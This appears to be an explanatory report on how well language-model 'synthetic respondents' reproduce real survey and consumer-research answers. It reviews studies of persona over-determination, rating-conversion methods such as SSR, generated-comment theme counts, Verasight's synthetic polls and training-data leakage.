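In October 2026, Suchecki and Florès ran the most direct test of over-determination so far. They built 14,000 personas, each from a real participant in the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 of the participant's survey answers, covering country, circumstances such as age and household income, and 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions "as a consumer with these attributes", and the researchers compared these answers with the real participants' answers.

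The table sets the variance of the human answers to 1. The figures are averages over the 15 questions, so the last row does not exactly equal the first row divided by the third.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Share of its own variance the persona explains | 19% | 70% | 73% |

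Gemini's answers had only about an eighth less variance than the human answers, so they might have passed a check of the spread alone. But most of their variation came from the persona, which is the wrong reason for answers to vary.

Noise probably doesn't fully explain why people's answers are less predictable than GPT-5-mini's. People do misread questions or answer differently on a bad day, which makes their opinions look less predictable than they are. But Suchecki and Florès calculated that noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to close the gap, which is hard to believe of a professional survey.

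Although the models' answers were more predictable, they predicted individuals poorly. They correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the person behind the persona, while an ordinary regression using the same 31 attributes and fitted to other people's answers reached 0.44. Asking the model repeatedly also recovered little of the missing individual variation. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variation between repeats was only 12% of the human variation that the persona could not explain.

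The models' answers depended on different traits than people's answers did. On personal responsibility for climate change, country was the best predictor of people's answers. One persona line about caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% for people. Suchecki and Florès call this semantic anchoring: the model gives the most weight to the trait that sounds most like the question. In a toothpaste survey, a persona that "cares about the environment" would probably be far too enthusiastic about a recyclable tube.

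Chen and colleagues examined how over-determination could affect a marketing decision. They had four models, two versions of Claude and two of Llama, answer questions from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical gap between the most and least favourable segments was more than twice the real one in both surveys. Its answers identified the wrong segment as the most favourable in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

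Some of this must be sampling noise, because the human figures came from the full surveys, while the model figures came from only about 100 profiles per question. With seven political categories sharing 100 profiles, chance alone can put the highest and lowest categories 25 points apart, so the rate of wrong segments is probably overstated. But noise on that scale can't explain the largest errors. On whether people or the government should take responsibility for providing for everyone, education groups differed by less than 5 points in the surveys and by 74 points in the simulation (95% interval: 60 to 86).

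### Opinions that fit together too neatly

A synthetic respondent's answers to different questions also resemble one another too much. Real people hold odd combinations of views, and a person's opinion on taxes is a poor guide to their opinion on veterans' health care.

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) tested 28 models on 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. It measured how much of the variation in the answers a single underlying dimension could capture, and how strongly the answers depended on one another overall. The models' answers were substantially more constrained, or tied to one another, than people's. Holding the persona's traits constant removed far more of this constraint from the models' answers than from people's, so the traits accounted for much of the constraint in the models. The main dimension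 was too strong in the models' answers, which also lacked weaker patterns found in the human data.

Suchecki and Florès measured a similar loss. People's answers to the 15 questions varied along the equivalent of 9.7 independent dimensions, compared with 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. A firm that groups synthetic shoppers by their answers will therefore tend to find a few tidy types.

Newer models' answers are still too uniform and too predictable. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol with real respondents to US political surveys. The models' opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. GPT-6.1-Sol had the worst result on every measure they compared. It answered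 all of a persona's questions together, which may have encouraged consistency, while the other two models answered them separately.

### Groups can be exaggerated or flattened

Other research seems to find the opposite fault. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that models used in place of human participants "misportray and flatten identity groups". *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) compared the differences between demographic groups in website ratings, survey answers and moral decisions with the differences between matching personas. The personas often gave very similar answers even when the real groups differed substantially.

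"Flattening" can mean that members of the same group become too alike or that different groups do. Only the first is compatible with over-determination. In Suchecki and Florès's data, differences between groups are too large on some questions and too small on others. On whether children should learn obedience, the persona produced more than five times as much variation among synthetic respondents as among people, and the list of values included one about following rules. On interest in politics, it produced half as much or less. No value in the list was about politics, and 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested".

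If nearly every persona gives the same answer, the true gap between two segments could be larger than the simulated one, so a firm can't assume it is smaller.

### Whose views a model gives by default

When most personas give the same answer, it matters which answer it is. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, compared models' opinions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Chen and colleagues summarise it as showing that the models were closer to some groups than to others instead of representing the population neutrally. Suchecki and Florès cite it as evidence that some models trained on human feedback lean left.

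Their own data show that a detailed persona does not remove such defaults. Compared with the people they were built from, synthetic respondents were more interested in politics, felt more responsible for the climate, supported redistribution more and valued obedience less. The average answer was off by about half a standard deviation of the human answers. One person in five said they were not at all interested in politics, compared with one synthetic respondent in a thousand. If models treat product categories the same way, a synthetic panel will include too few people who don't care about toothpaste, who are the most likely to buy whatever is cheapest.

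Some defaults differ between models. Gemini's simulated respondents were 0.56 standard deviations less trusting of other people than the real participants, and GPT-5-mini's were 0.49 standard deviations more trusting. A correction developed for one model could therefore make another model's answers worse.

Adding a persona can even make simulated answers worse. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models the same World Values Survey questions with and without the traits of real American respondents. The traits did not clearly improve the answers overall, and the answers that got worse were disproportionately those to a few questions and those for underrepresented groups.

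### Adding noise, detail or stable quirks

Making simulated answers more random doesn't reproduce the variety in real opinion, which comes mostly from different people holding different and fairly stable views. Bang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, instructions to avoid following a party line, and invented life stories. These weakened the links between opinions, but mainly because each persona answered less consistently. With these changes, Qwen's personas switched sides on 15% to 18% of the questions when asked again, compared with 8% for real respondents asked ten days apart.

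Bang and colleagues' own remedy, latent-predisposition personas, tries to supply it directly. The method has four steps:

1. Each persona receives randomly drawn traits that no demographic table contains, namely a level of political engagement, priorities among six values, and departures from its party's line on particular issues. Less engaged personas depart more often.
2. The model gives probabilities for each possible answer.
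3. A mathematical adjustment sharpens the probabilities, so that a persona mostly repeats itself when asked again.
4. Calibration shifts the results to match real survey totals, overall or within each party.

The researchers scored each method by how far its table of correlations between questions was from the human one. On one survey, two samples of real people differed by 1.10. With Qwen at 90% of human consistency, the new personas scored 1.65 and the best alternative scored 2.15. The new personas had the lowest error with both open models on all three surveys. Replacing the new traits with hobbies and daily routines in the same format made the results worse, so longer prompts did not cause the gain.

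With GPT-6.1-Sol, the method did better than its rivals when the researchers calibrated to overall totals, but worse than a simple instruction to be diverse when they calibrated within parties. Even the improved personas overreacted to persuasion. Slanted news stories moved real people's opinions by 0.10 standard deviations on average, ordinary Qwen personas' by 0.64, and the improved personas' by 0.39 to 0.48. An advertising test on such personas would exaggerate the advertisement's effect.

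All of this evidence comes from American politics, where party positions give researchers a clear baseline for departures. A firm would have to find an equivalent baseline for a product like toothpaste and would need real survey totals for the calibration.

In *Beyond Demographics* (2024), giving a persona demographic traits alone did not align the model's opinions with people's. Adding one of a real person's beliefs greatly improved the match on related topics but not on unrelated ones.

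Long, truthful personas have a similar limit. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 full personas and found that its average answers to 133 questions correlated with the human averages at 0.77. After each question's average was subtracted, the model's answers barely tracked the individual's. On policy questions, the model recovered about a quarter of the variation specific to a person's response to a particular question, but on other questions it recovered less than 1%. The study could not determine whether the personas lacked the relevant facts or the model failed to use them.

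In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) argue that adding detail to personas will never be enough, because a persona is a list of fixed traits and people behave differently in different situations. They prove, under two assumptions, that fixed personas cannot reproduce behaviour that depends jointly on the population and its circumstances. For example, the same parent may buy the premium toothpaste on payday and the cheapest a week before it. How much this matters in practice has to be measured, and it will vary by product.

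### Asking for the whole distribution

A model may be able to describe a spread of answers that it can't produce one answer at a time. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) showed this with a biased coin. The model's probabilities for heads and tails were badly off, but it was much more accurate when it stated the percentages or wrote out 30 flips in a row.

The toothpaste firm could therefore skip the 1,000 personas and ask the model once what percentage of American shoppers would give each rating. Jang and colleagues did this for 100 Pew questions. The total variation distance from the real answers was 0.46 with 100 personas per question and 0.22 with a single request for percentages. The single request was much more accurate and cost far less, but an error of 0.22 still means that 22% of the answers were assigned to the wrong options.

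A firm that needs individual answers has other options. Jang and colleagues cut the error by 21% by varying the question's wording and the order of the options from one persona to the next. In verbalised sampling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains, the model writes several candidate answers with a probability for each, and software draws one of them. *Sample What You Say* trains models to sample from the distributions they state. It also points out that restoring diversity is not the same as matching a particular distribution. For example, a panel's ratings could be spread evenly from 1 to 5 when real consumers' ratings are not.

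Asking a model for percentages can improve its overall results without improving its results for demographic segments. Chen and colleagues asked for percentages persona by persona and scored the overall mismatch from 0 (identical) to 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the score fell from 0.082 to 0.017 on the American survey and from 0.274 to 0.037 on the international one. But the model exaggerated the influence of demographic traits about as much as before, and slightly more on the American survey. Smaller models often failed to return usable percentages, and Llama 3.1 8B failed 85% of the time on the international questions.

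## How generated comments are turned into ratings and counts

A firm can ask a simulated shopper to write a sentence or two about a toothpaste instead of picking a number. It can then score each comment, so that "I'd probably try it, but it costs more than mine" might become a 4 out of 5. Or it can sort the comments by theme and report that 30% of shoppers mention price. Both kinds of figure look like survey results, but they depend on how the comments were scored or counted as well as on what the comments say.

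### Three ways to get a rating

Maier and colleagues compared three ways of getting purchase intent ratings for their 57 personal care concepts:

- In direct rating, the model looks at the concept and replies with a single digit.
- In follow-up rating, the model writes a short comment. A new instance of the same model, with instructions to act as a rating expert and some examples to follow, then turns the comment into a digit.
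- In semantic similarity rating (SSR), software compares the same comment with five reference sentences, one for each rating, and divides the comment among the ratings according to how close it is to each sentence.

The authors all work for PyMC Labs or Colgate-Palmolive, so this was not an independent evaluation.

| | GPT-4o: similarity | GPT-4o: attainable correlation | Gemini 2.0 Flash: similarity | Gemini 2.0 Flash: attainable correlation |
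|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.26 | 82% | 0.39 | 80% |
| Follow-up rating | 0.72 | 85% | 0.59 | 92% |
| SSR | 0.88 | 90% | 0.80 | 91% |

Similarity is one minus the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the synthetic and human ratings, averaged over the 57 surveys. The other columns show how well the synthetic panel ranked the products, as a percentage of what a second survey of people would achieve. To estimate that benchmark, the researchers split each survey's participants into random halves 2,000 times and correlated the two halves' average product ratings. A model that predicted every product's exact average would score above 100%, because each half has its own sampling error.

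Having GPT-4o write a comment first corrected much of its tendency to answer 3, and SSR corrected more. The gains in ranking were smaller and less consistent. With Gemini, SSR did no better than follow-up rating. When GPT-4o was given the concept as plain text instead of a picture, single-digit ratings reached 90% of the attainable correlation and SSR reached 83%. A firm that only wants to know which of five concepts is best may therefore gain nothing from SSR.

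The models used some of what was on the slides. The researchers trained a conventional prediction model on half of the surveys, using the participants' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source. It reached 65% of the attainable correlation on the other half, compared with 88% for SSR with GPT-4o.

However, the synthetic panels exaggerated the differences between products. With GPT-4o and SSR, the product averages had a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 for people (the paper gives both figures). Maier and colleagues suggest that the wider range could help companies choose among early ideas. But it could also make one toothpaste seem much more popular than another when real shoppers barely prefer it.

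### A worked example of SSR

SSR uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two of these lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. Suppose the comment about trying the toothpaste has these invented similarities to the five reference sentences.

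| Rating | Similarity | Share if divided by the sum | After subtracting the lowest | Share under SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 13% | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 17% | 0.08 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 21% | 0.16 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.58 | 26% | 0.28 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 23% | 0.22 | 30% |
| Average rating | | 3.29 | | 3.86 |

Dividing each similarity by the sum of them all, 2.24, gives an almost flat distribution, even though the comment is clearly favourable. Real similarities can be even closer together. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, reports that the highest and lowest typically differ by only 0.05 to 0.10. For one comment that began "Maybe", they ranged from 0.81 to 0.90.

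Maier and colleagues therefore subtract the lowest similarity first. If *s*ᵣ is the similarity to the reference sentence for rating *r*, the share that rating receives is

*p*(*r*) = (*s*ᵣ − *s*ₘᵢₙ) / Σ (*s*ₖ − *s*ₘᵢₙ), summed over all five ratings *k*.

In the example, the differences add up to 0.74, so a rating of 4 gets 0.28/0.74, or 38%.

This formula always gives one rating a share of zero. The full version has a constant that can offset this, and a temperature-like setting that sharpens or flattens the result. Maier and colleagues left the constant at 0 and the setting at 1, so neither had any effect. Lowering the setting to 0.5 would raise the same comment's share for a rating of 4 from 38% to 49%. They also repeated the calculation with six sets of reference sentences and averaged the results.

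### Spread that comes from the conversion

Suppose 1,000 synthetic shoppers all wrote that same comment. A person scoring the comments would probably give each one a 4. SSR would produce a distribution with 11% of ratings at 2, 22% at 3, 38% at 4 and 30% at 5, and a standard deviation of 0.96. The firm would see a sizeable group of doubters, although all the simulated shoppers had expressed the same view.

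By the law of total variance, the spread of the reported ratings combines the spread within each comment's distribution with the differences between comments. Only the differences between comments reflect disagreement among the simulated shoppers. SSR can therefore produce a realistic spread even if the comments are nearly identical, which is a real risk because models tend to give similar answers. Even a comment that copied the fifth reference sentence word for word would usually count only partly as a 5, because it would be closer to some of the other sentences than to the furthest one.

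Maier and colleagues used follow-up rating and SSR to convert the same comments into ratings, so GPT-4o's improvement from 0.72 with follow-up rating to 0.88 with SSR came entirely from the change in conversion method.

One defense of the spread in SSR's ratings is that comments are ambiguous. "I'd probably buy it" might mean a 4 to one reader and a 5 to another. This is a fair point, since real people who write the same words may well tick different boxes. But SSR calculates its percentages from distances between sentences, not from the boxes people tick. Researchers could test these percentages by collecting both a comment and a rating from several thousand shoppers, then checking whether the ratings of people with similar comments spread out as SSR predicts.

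### Independent tests of the conversion

Vera Pichardo tested the conversion on texts with a known intended rating. The first set was 69 short comments written by people, covering satisfaction, trust, purchase intent and five other topics. SSR gave the intended rating for 67% of them at its best setting, and for 77% with the OpenAI embedding model that Maier and colleagues used. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 87% right when simply asked for a rating.

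Claude then wrote 345 comments, each meant to express a particular rating.

| | Intended rating recovered | Average error | Variance of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 50% | +0.08 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.15 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o did about as well as Claude, so Claude's advantage over SSR did not depend on rating comments it had written itself. Small errors are desirable in a measuring tool, but Vera Pichardo calls the models' tightly grouped errors "variance compression" and treats SSR's larger errors as honest uncertainty. A better argument for SSR is that its errors nearly cancelled out, so it may give a more accurate average over many comments while spreading the individual ratings too widely. SSR also beat Claude on the 40 comments about purchase intent, by 70% to 57%.

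This version of SSR used a different formula from Maier and colleagues' and rounded each result to a single rating, so the error rates don't apply exactly to their version. The test also had no survey respondents and doesn't show whether real shoppers would have written such comments.

The wording of the reference sentences had a large effect. In a pilot with 17 comments, replacing formal survey language ("I am very dissatisfied") with everyday descriptions of an experience raised the success rate from 53% to 82%. Maier and colleagues hand-tuned their own reference sentences on the same 57 surveys they used to evaluate SSR. They acknowledge that nobody knows how well the sentences would work on other surveys, so a firm testing garden tools can't assume it will get the same 90%.

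Ordinary embeddings capture more than a writer's attitude, so two comments about toothpaste prices may have similar embeddings even though one writer is delighted and the other is annoyed. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tested whether people gave higher ratings to statements whose embeddings were closer to those of their own written opinions. Embeddings tuned to reflect preferences tracked the ratings better than ordinary ones.

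Maier and colleagues blame the poor distributions on asking models for numbers, but the evidence elsewhere is mixed. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues simulated 32 million answers to political surveys, using ten open models and eight ways of eliciting an answer. On three of the four surveys, models predicted individuals' answers less well when they wrote freely and then classified their own text than when they chose an option immediately. On the fourth, the only one with five-point ratings, writing first did slightly better. The best way to match the overall distribution was to have the model state a probability for every option. The study did not test SSR and covered political surveys rather than consumer products, but its results are a reason to compare SSR with stated probabilities before paying for thousands of comments.

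A firm also can't use a better match to work out how wrong its next survey might be. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) place SSR among methods that can improve predictions but provide no statistical guarantee about the result.

### Realistic ratings that cannot rank products

Maier and colleagues found that Gemini's ratings looked more human but ranked products less accurately when the prompt left out demographic details. Averaged over the six sets of reference sentences, similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but SSR fell from 91% of the attainable correlation to 16%. Even with the best set, SSR fell from 92% to 50%. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern with text descriptions, as similarity rose from 0.84 to 0.91 and SSR fell from 83% of the attainable correlation to 47%.

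This can happen because people gave most of the 57 concepts very similar ratings, mainly 4s and 5s. A program that returned the same mix of 4s and 5s for every product would match the human results fairly well but be useless for choosing a product. A vendor who shows only matching histograms has not ruled out that its program does this.

Maier and colleagues suggest that a model without a detailed persona generally rates products more positively and makes too little use of the concept. Their figures suggest that the conversion of comments into ratings also lowered the correlation. When Gemini rated the comments it had written without demographics, the ratings reached 64% of the attainable correlation, compared with 16% for SSR averaged over the six sets. The comments evidently contained information about the products that SSR did not recover.

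Demographic details made the panels more useful. GPT-4o's middle-aged synthetic shoppers expressed the most interest, and those with money problems expressed less, as was true of the real participants. Patterns by gender, region and ethnicity were less reliable, and the researchers advise caution about subgroup results.

### Why a theme count is not a share of customers

Instead of scoring comments, the toothpaste firm might tag each one with the subjects it mentions. If 300 of 1,000 generated comments bring up price, the slide says "30% mention price". Using *B* again for a persona, that figure estimates

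Σ P(*B*) × P(the model mentions price | *B*, prompt), summed over all personas.

The second factor depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. A prompt that states the price or asks for "concerns" will raise it even if customers' opinions have not changed. The figure measures how often the model writes about price, no matter how many comments the firm generates.

Counts from real open-ended answers are also limited, since a shopper who minds the price may write only about the flavour. But they show how many people raised a subject themselves, which counts of generated comments cannot.

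Longer comments alone can inflate the number that mention a topic. Suppose real shoppers each make one point, and 30% of those points are about price. If each generated comment makes three points, each with a 30% chance of being about price, the share of comments that mention price becomes 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The firm would report that two thirds of shoppers mention price, even though price still makes up 30% of all the points.

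Generated answers tend to be too long. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, France and Albinsson (2026) gave six models the same kinds of task that 173 American students had completed on paper. The students wrote words they associated with five cities and finished sentences about a good or bad trip. The students' answers were among the shortest on every task, and usually the shortest.

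The models covered many of the same broad topics as the students, but with different emphasis. Bachelorette parties were among the ten most distinctive terms for Nashville in both models examined closely, but not among the students' top ten. Casinos appeared in several of the topics that software found in the students' answers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned them too rarely to produce a casino topic, even though Las Vegas was one of the five cities.

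France and Albinsson chose Gemini's settings to make its variety of words close to the students'. Much of that variety came from invented adjectives such as "gumboscented" and "walletemptying" rather than a wider range of topics. A firm that checks only whether its comments use varied language could miss this.

Other common text scores have the same weakness. *Polypersona* (Dash, Karri and colleagues, 2025) trained models on simulated survey answers and evaluated them partly with BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure how closely two texts match in wording or meaning. A comment about price can score well on all three even if hardly any real customer would make it.

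### One prompt for 50 comments, or 50 prompts

A firm that wants 50 comments can send 50 separate prompts or ask for all 50 at once. The two methods give different counts.

With separate prompts, no comment can influence another, which is why Tsai and Lai (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, used a separate call for every synthetic respondent. But the model may write its most likely comment again and again. In Jang and colleagues' tests, more than 94% of separate calls returned the same option when all options should have come up equally often. If the most likely comment about the toothpaste mentions price, nearly all 50 comments might mention it. Giving each prompt a different persona adds variety, but the comments differ mostly in ways the personas suggest.

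When a model writes all the comments in one response, it can use the earlier ones as context and avoid repeating them. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) found that listing candidates in one pass gave more diversity than sampling them separately, at comparable quality. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests whether models can imitate random draws from a given distribution, found that asking for a list generally improved the match, though one small Llama model did worse. The researchers limited lists to 35 items because models skipped items or cut longer lists short. A request for 50 comments may therefore produce fewer than 50.

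Neither study involved consumer comments. A varied list can still be misleading. If the model works through price, flavour, packaging and sore gums in turn, each might appear in a quarter of the comments, even if 30% of real customers would mention price and only 1% would mention sore gums. The 50 comments aren't independent, so the usual margin of error for a sample of 50 doesn't apply.

A list of themes is more useful for finding out what customers might say than for estimating how many would say it. The toothpaste firm could use the themes as answer options in a survey of real shoppers, with space to write in anything the model missed.

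### Missing complaints and false politeness

*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) compared generated reasons with real ones. The researchers, from the company Kairosity, showed three sunscreen concepts to 94 Indian women, who rated each and explained why. Language models then sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence and how the product felt in daily use. Each reason counted as either supporting or blocking a purchase.

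Adding the women's reasons to what the researchers knew about each woman and product cut the average error in predicting their ratings from 0.86 to 0.63 points. But the women wrote their reasons after giving the ratings, so some may have been justifying their scores.

A model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family then predicted each woman's reasons from her background, her sunscreen habits and the concept. On 30 difficult cases, it found 63% of the reasons the women had given, but only 21% of the reasons it listed were among them. This implies it listed roughly three times as many reasons as the women did. Such extra detail can inflate a theme count.

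The model's reasons also made the predictions worse. The average error was 2.28 rating points with them, compared with 1.76 with no reasons, 1.85 with reasons shuffled among the women, and 1.28 with the women's own reasons. Thirty hard cases can't show how often this happens in general, but reasons taken from comments that another model, Gemma 4, wrote as simulated shoppers often made the predictions worse too.

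Pandey and Jajoo call the common fault "concept echoing", meaning that the model repeated the selling points on the slide, including ones that the person had rejected. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, so the researchers coded the natural ingredients as a reason not to buy. A simulated answer might present the same ingredients as a reason to buy, because the slide does. A count of themes would then include an extra supporter of natural ingredients and miss a complaint.

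In a milder example from the city study, "dirty" and "homeless" were among the top words in the students' topics. The prompt had asked Gemini for both positive and negative aspects, but neither word was among its top words, which included "grimy" and "gritty charm". A tourism office relying on Gemini's answers might conclude that visitors find the grit appealing.

Tsai and Lai found that models can describe a design correctly and still wrongly predict how people react to it. In six experiments with logos and colours, their synthetic consumers passed every check of whether they had identified the visual feature being tested. But one model rated a product as more comfortable with an angular logo than with a circular one, the opposite of the established human result. A detailed and accurate description of a package in a generated comment is therefore weak evidence that the reaction is realistic.

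Generated comments are not always too positive. Maier and colleagues found that their synthetic consumers rarely held back criticism and rated unattractive products lower than people did. But they compared selected comments instead of counting complaints, and people were asked what they liked or didn't like about the concept, while the models were prompted to state how likely they were to buy it. Tigre and Souto, however, cite a study by Kaiser and colleagues that found a very large positive bias of 1.96 standard deviations.

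The same model can also give ratings that are too low or too high. In Maier and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's average rating was too low when it answered with a digit. When it wrote comments without a demographic persona and then rated them itself, its average was 4.61, compared with 4.0 for people.

Pandey and Jajoo tried to recover the missing extremes by generating a sceptical, a balanced and an enthusiastic answer for each woman and product. One of these was often a good match, and picking the best one with hindsight worked much better than averaging them. But choosing with only the information available in advance did about as well as averaging. A firm can get more complaints by asking for sceptics, but then the firm decides the share of complaints. If a third of the prompts ask for a sceptic, about a third of the comments will be sceptical, whatever real shoppers think.

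## How synthetic samples compare with real surveys

Researchers can check simulated answers by asking people and a model the same questions. Most of the organisations that have done this have a commercial interest in the result. Verasight, which has run a long series of tests, sells surveys of people, while StatSocial sells digital twins. Pew Research Center sells neither, but its work is polling people. Errors on individual questions range from under 2 percentage points to more than 30, depending largely on the topic.

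### Verasight's synthetic polls

In June 2025 Verasight polled 1,500 American adults and had language models answer as each of them. Morris reports in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* that the average error ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was off by about 4 points on President Trump's overall approval, but its errors for demographic subgroups averaged 8 points and reached 30 for small ones. About a fifth of the people who disapproved of Trump had synthetic counterparts who approved of him. On a less familiar question, about loosening local zoning rules so builders could add more homes, the model misidentified the most common answer and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

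More information about each person did not reliably help. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* switched to GPT-5, asked it to reason step by step, and added turnout records and each person's view of Trump's tariffs. Estimates of the congressional vote improved, but estimates of Trump's approval got worse.

In June 2026, Morris and colleagues tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could. It had four main steps:

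1. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from US Census Bureau records, so that each persona had the age, income, education and location of a real person.
2. Statistical models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews filled in the persona's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news.
3. GPT-5.4 reasoned through each profile and gave a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions.
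4. The researchers weighted the results to match census totals and the political totals in the interviews.

The average error was 6.6 points. These are some of the individual results.

| Question | Average error per answer option |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress in 2026 | 1.8 points |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Value for money of military operations against Iran | 4.6 |
| Tariffs | 5.3 |
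| Single-payer health care | 6.5 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Voting for a new third party | 10.1 |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two results are about as close as a second real poll of 1,000 people would be. But party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in those two answers, and every persona included all three. An ordinary regression on the same traits should do about as well as the language model.

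The test also gave the simulation some advantages that a toothpaste firm would not have. The same 15,000 interviews supplied both the personas' politics and the real percentages used for comparison, so the two populations had similar politics from the start. Collecting that many interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel. The prompt also told the model how common "don't know" should be, from 2–5% on presidential approval to 18–35% on obscure policies, so the simulated rates of "don't know" were largely the researchers' own forecast.

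Asking the model to reason about the profile before answering reduced the average error the most, from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Combining GPT with Claude barely changed the error, which suggests that the two models make similar mistakes. Adding current news to the prompts made the results worse on most questions, because the model treated national figures in the news as instructions for each persona, so their answers converged.

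### A forecast of 14 Senate races

All of these tests used polls that Verasight had already run. In 2026 the company ran an out-of-sample test, which compares a model's output with real answers or events that the model cannot have seen in training. The test covered 14 competitive US Senate elections. For each state, the company drew 1,000 personas from a detailed population table that it had calibrated to the 2024 election and to Pew's figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol then estimated each persona's probability of voting for each side. The researchers froze the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with polling averages from the same date.

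| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count more. The margin is the gap between the two candidates' vote shares, so it moves by 2 points when 1% of voters switch sides. An error of 8.3 points in the margin is therefore an error of about 4.2 points in each candidate's share.

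Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* correctly concludes that they did not, but the polls' advantage was not large. Much of the error in both sets of forecasts was a lean shared by all the races, perhaps because opinion moved during the last five weeks. Since bias and other errors combine as squares, removing the lean leaves an error of about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts and 5.1 for the polls. Fourteen races are too few to distinguish a gap that small from luck, and one extra correct winner is no evidence of a difference. The synthetic forecasts were also compared with a polling average, which is a harder standard than the single survey a firm would normally buy.

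It is difficult to tell how much of the accuracy came from GPT-6-sol, because the personas already reflected the 2024 results and a state's last vote is a good predictor of its next one. A forecast from the same table of voters without a language model would be a useful baseline. If that forecast also missed by about 8 points, the model would have added very little.

The largest errors were for young voters, people who did not lean toward either party, and people who had not voted in 2024. These voters' choices are the hardest to infer from past loyalties. Many of the shoppers a toothpaste maker wants to win over are similarly hard to predict, because they have never bought its product and have no settled view of it.

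### How training data inflates accuracy

A model's training data may include the results of any survey published before its training ended, in press releases, news stories or tables. Researchers call this leakage. Even if the model doesn't reproduce the exact figure, a few articles about similar polls will move its answers closer to the real results.

Suppose a vendor tests its method on 20 published survey questions. The model's training data included the results for 15 of them, and its estimates are off by an average of 2 points on those and 12 points on the other five. The vendor can truthfully advertise an average error of 4.5 points, but a firm that asks about an unreleased toothpaste should expect an error closer to 12.

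Even in the earliest work, synthetic samples may have been less accurate for events after the model's training text ended. In Argyle and colleagues' simulation of US elections, GPT-3's error in the Republican vote share rose from 1.3 points for 2012 to 6.0 for 2020, the only one of the three elections held after that cutoff. Three elections are too few to establish a trend, and 2020 may have been harder to predict for other reasons.

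Verasight's table of 16 questions fits the leakage explanation only in part. The largest error was on the strike in Venezuela, which happened after GPT-5.4's training. But the model also missed by almost 9 points on statehood for Washington, D.C., which people have debated for decades. Its error was about half as large on military action against Iran, a subject in recent news. Opinions on that question presumably follow party lines, which may make them easier to predict. Familiarity and predictability both seem to matter, and a simple comparison of old and new topics doesn't separate them.

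In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and collected ratings from people and models. The changes significantly reduced the similarity between human and model ratings, by an amount that differed from model to model. The subject matter was nearly the same, so it can't account for much of the drop. Moral scenarios are very different from consumer products, but a firm might see the same drop if it validated a model on a well-known questionnaire and then wrote its own questions.

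Leakage is the main reason to be careful with vendors' accuracy figures. StatSocial advertises a mean absolute error of 3.3 points for its digital twins, compared with a typical 1 to 3 points for randomly recruited panels and 5 to 6 for opt-in panels. StatSocial's *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* attributes the twins' accuracy to building each respondent from observed behaviour. It says the company validated the twins against published benchmarks from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, which a language model could well have read. Leakage may not have occurred, but the 3.3 points can't be taken as the likely error on a new question.

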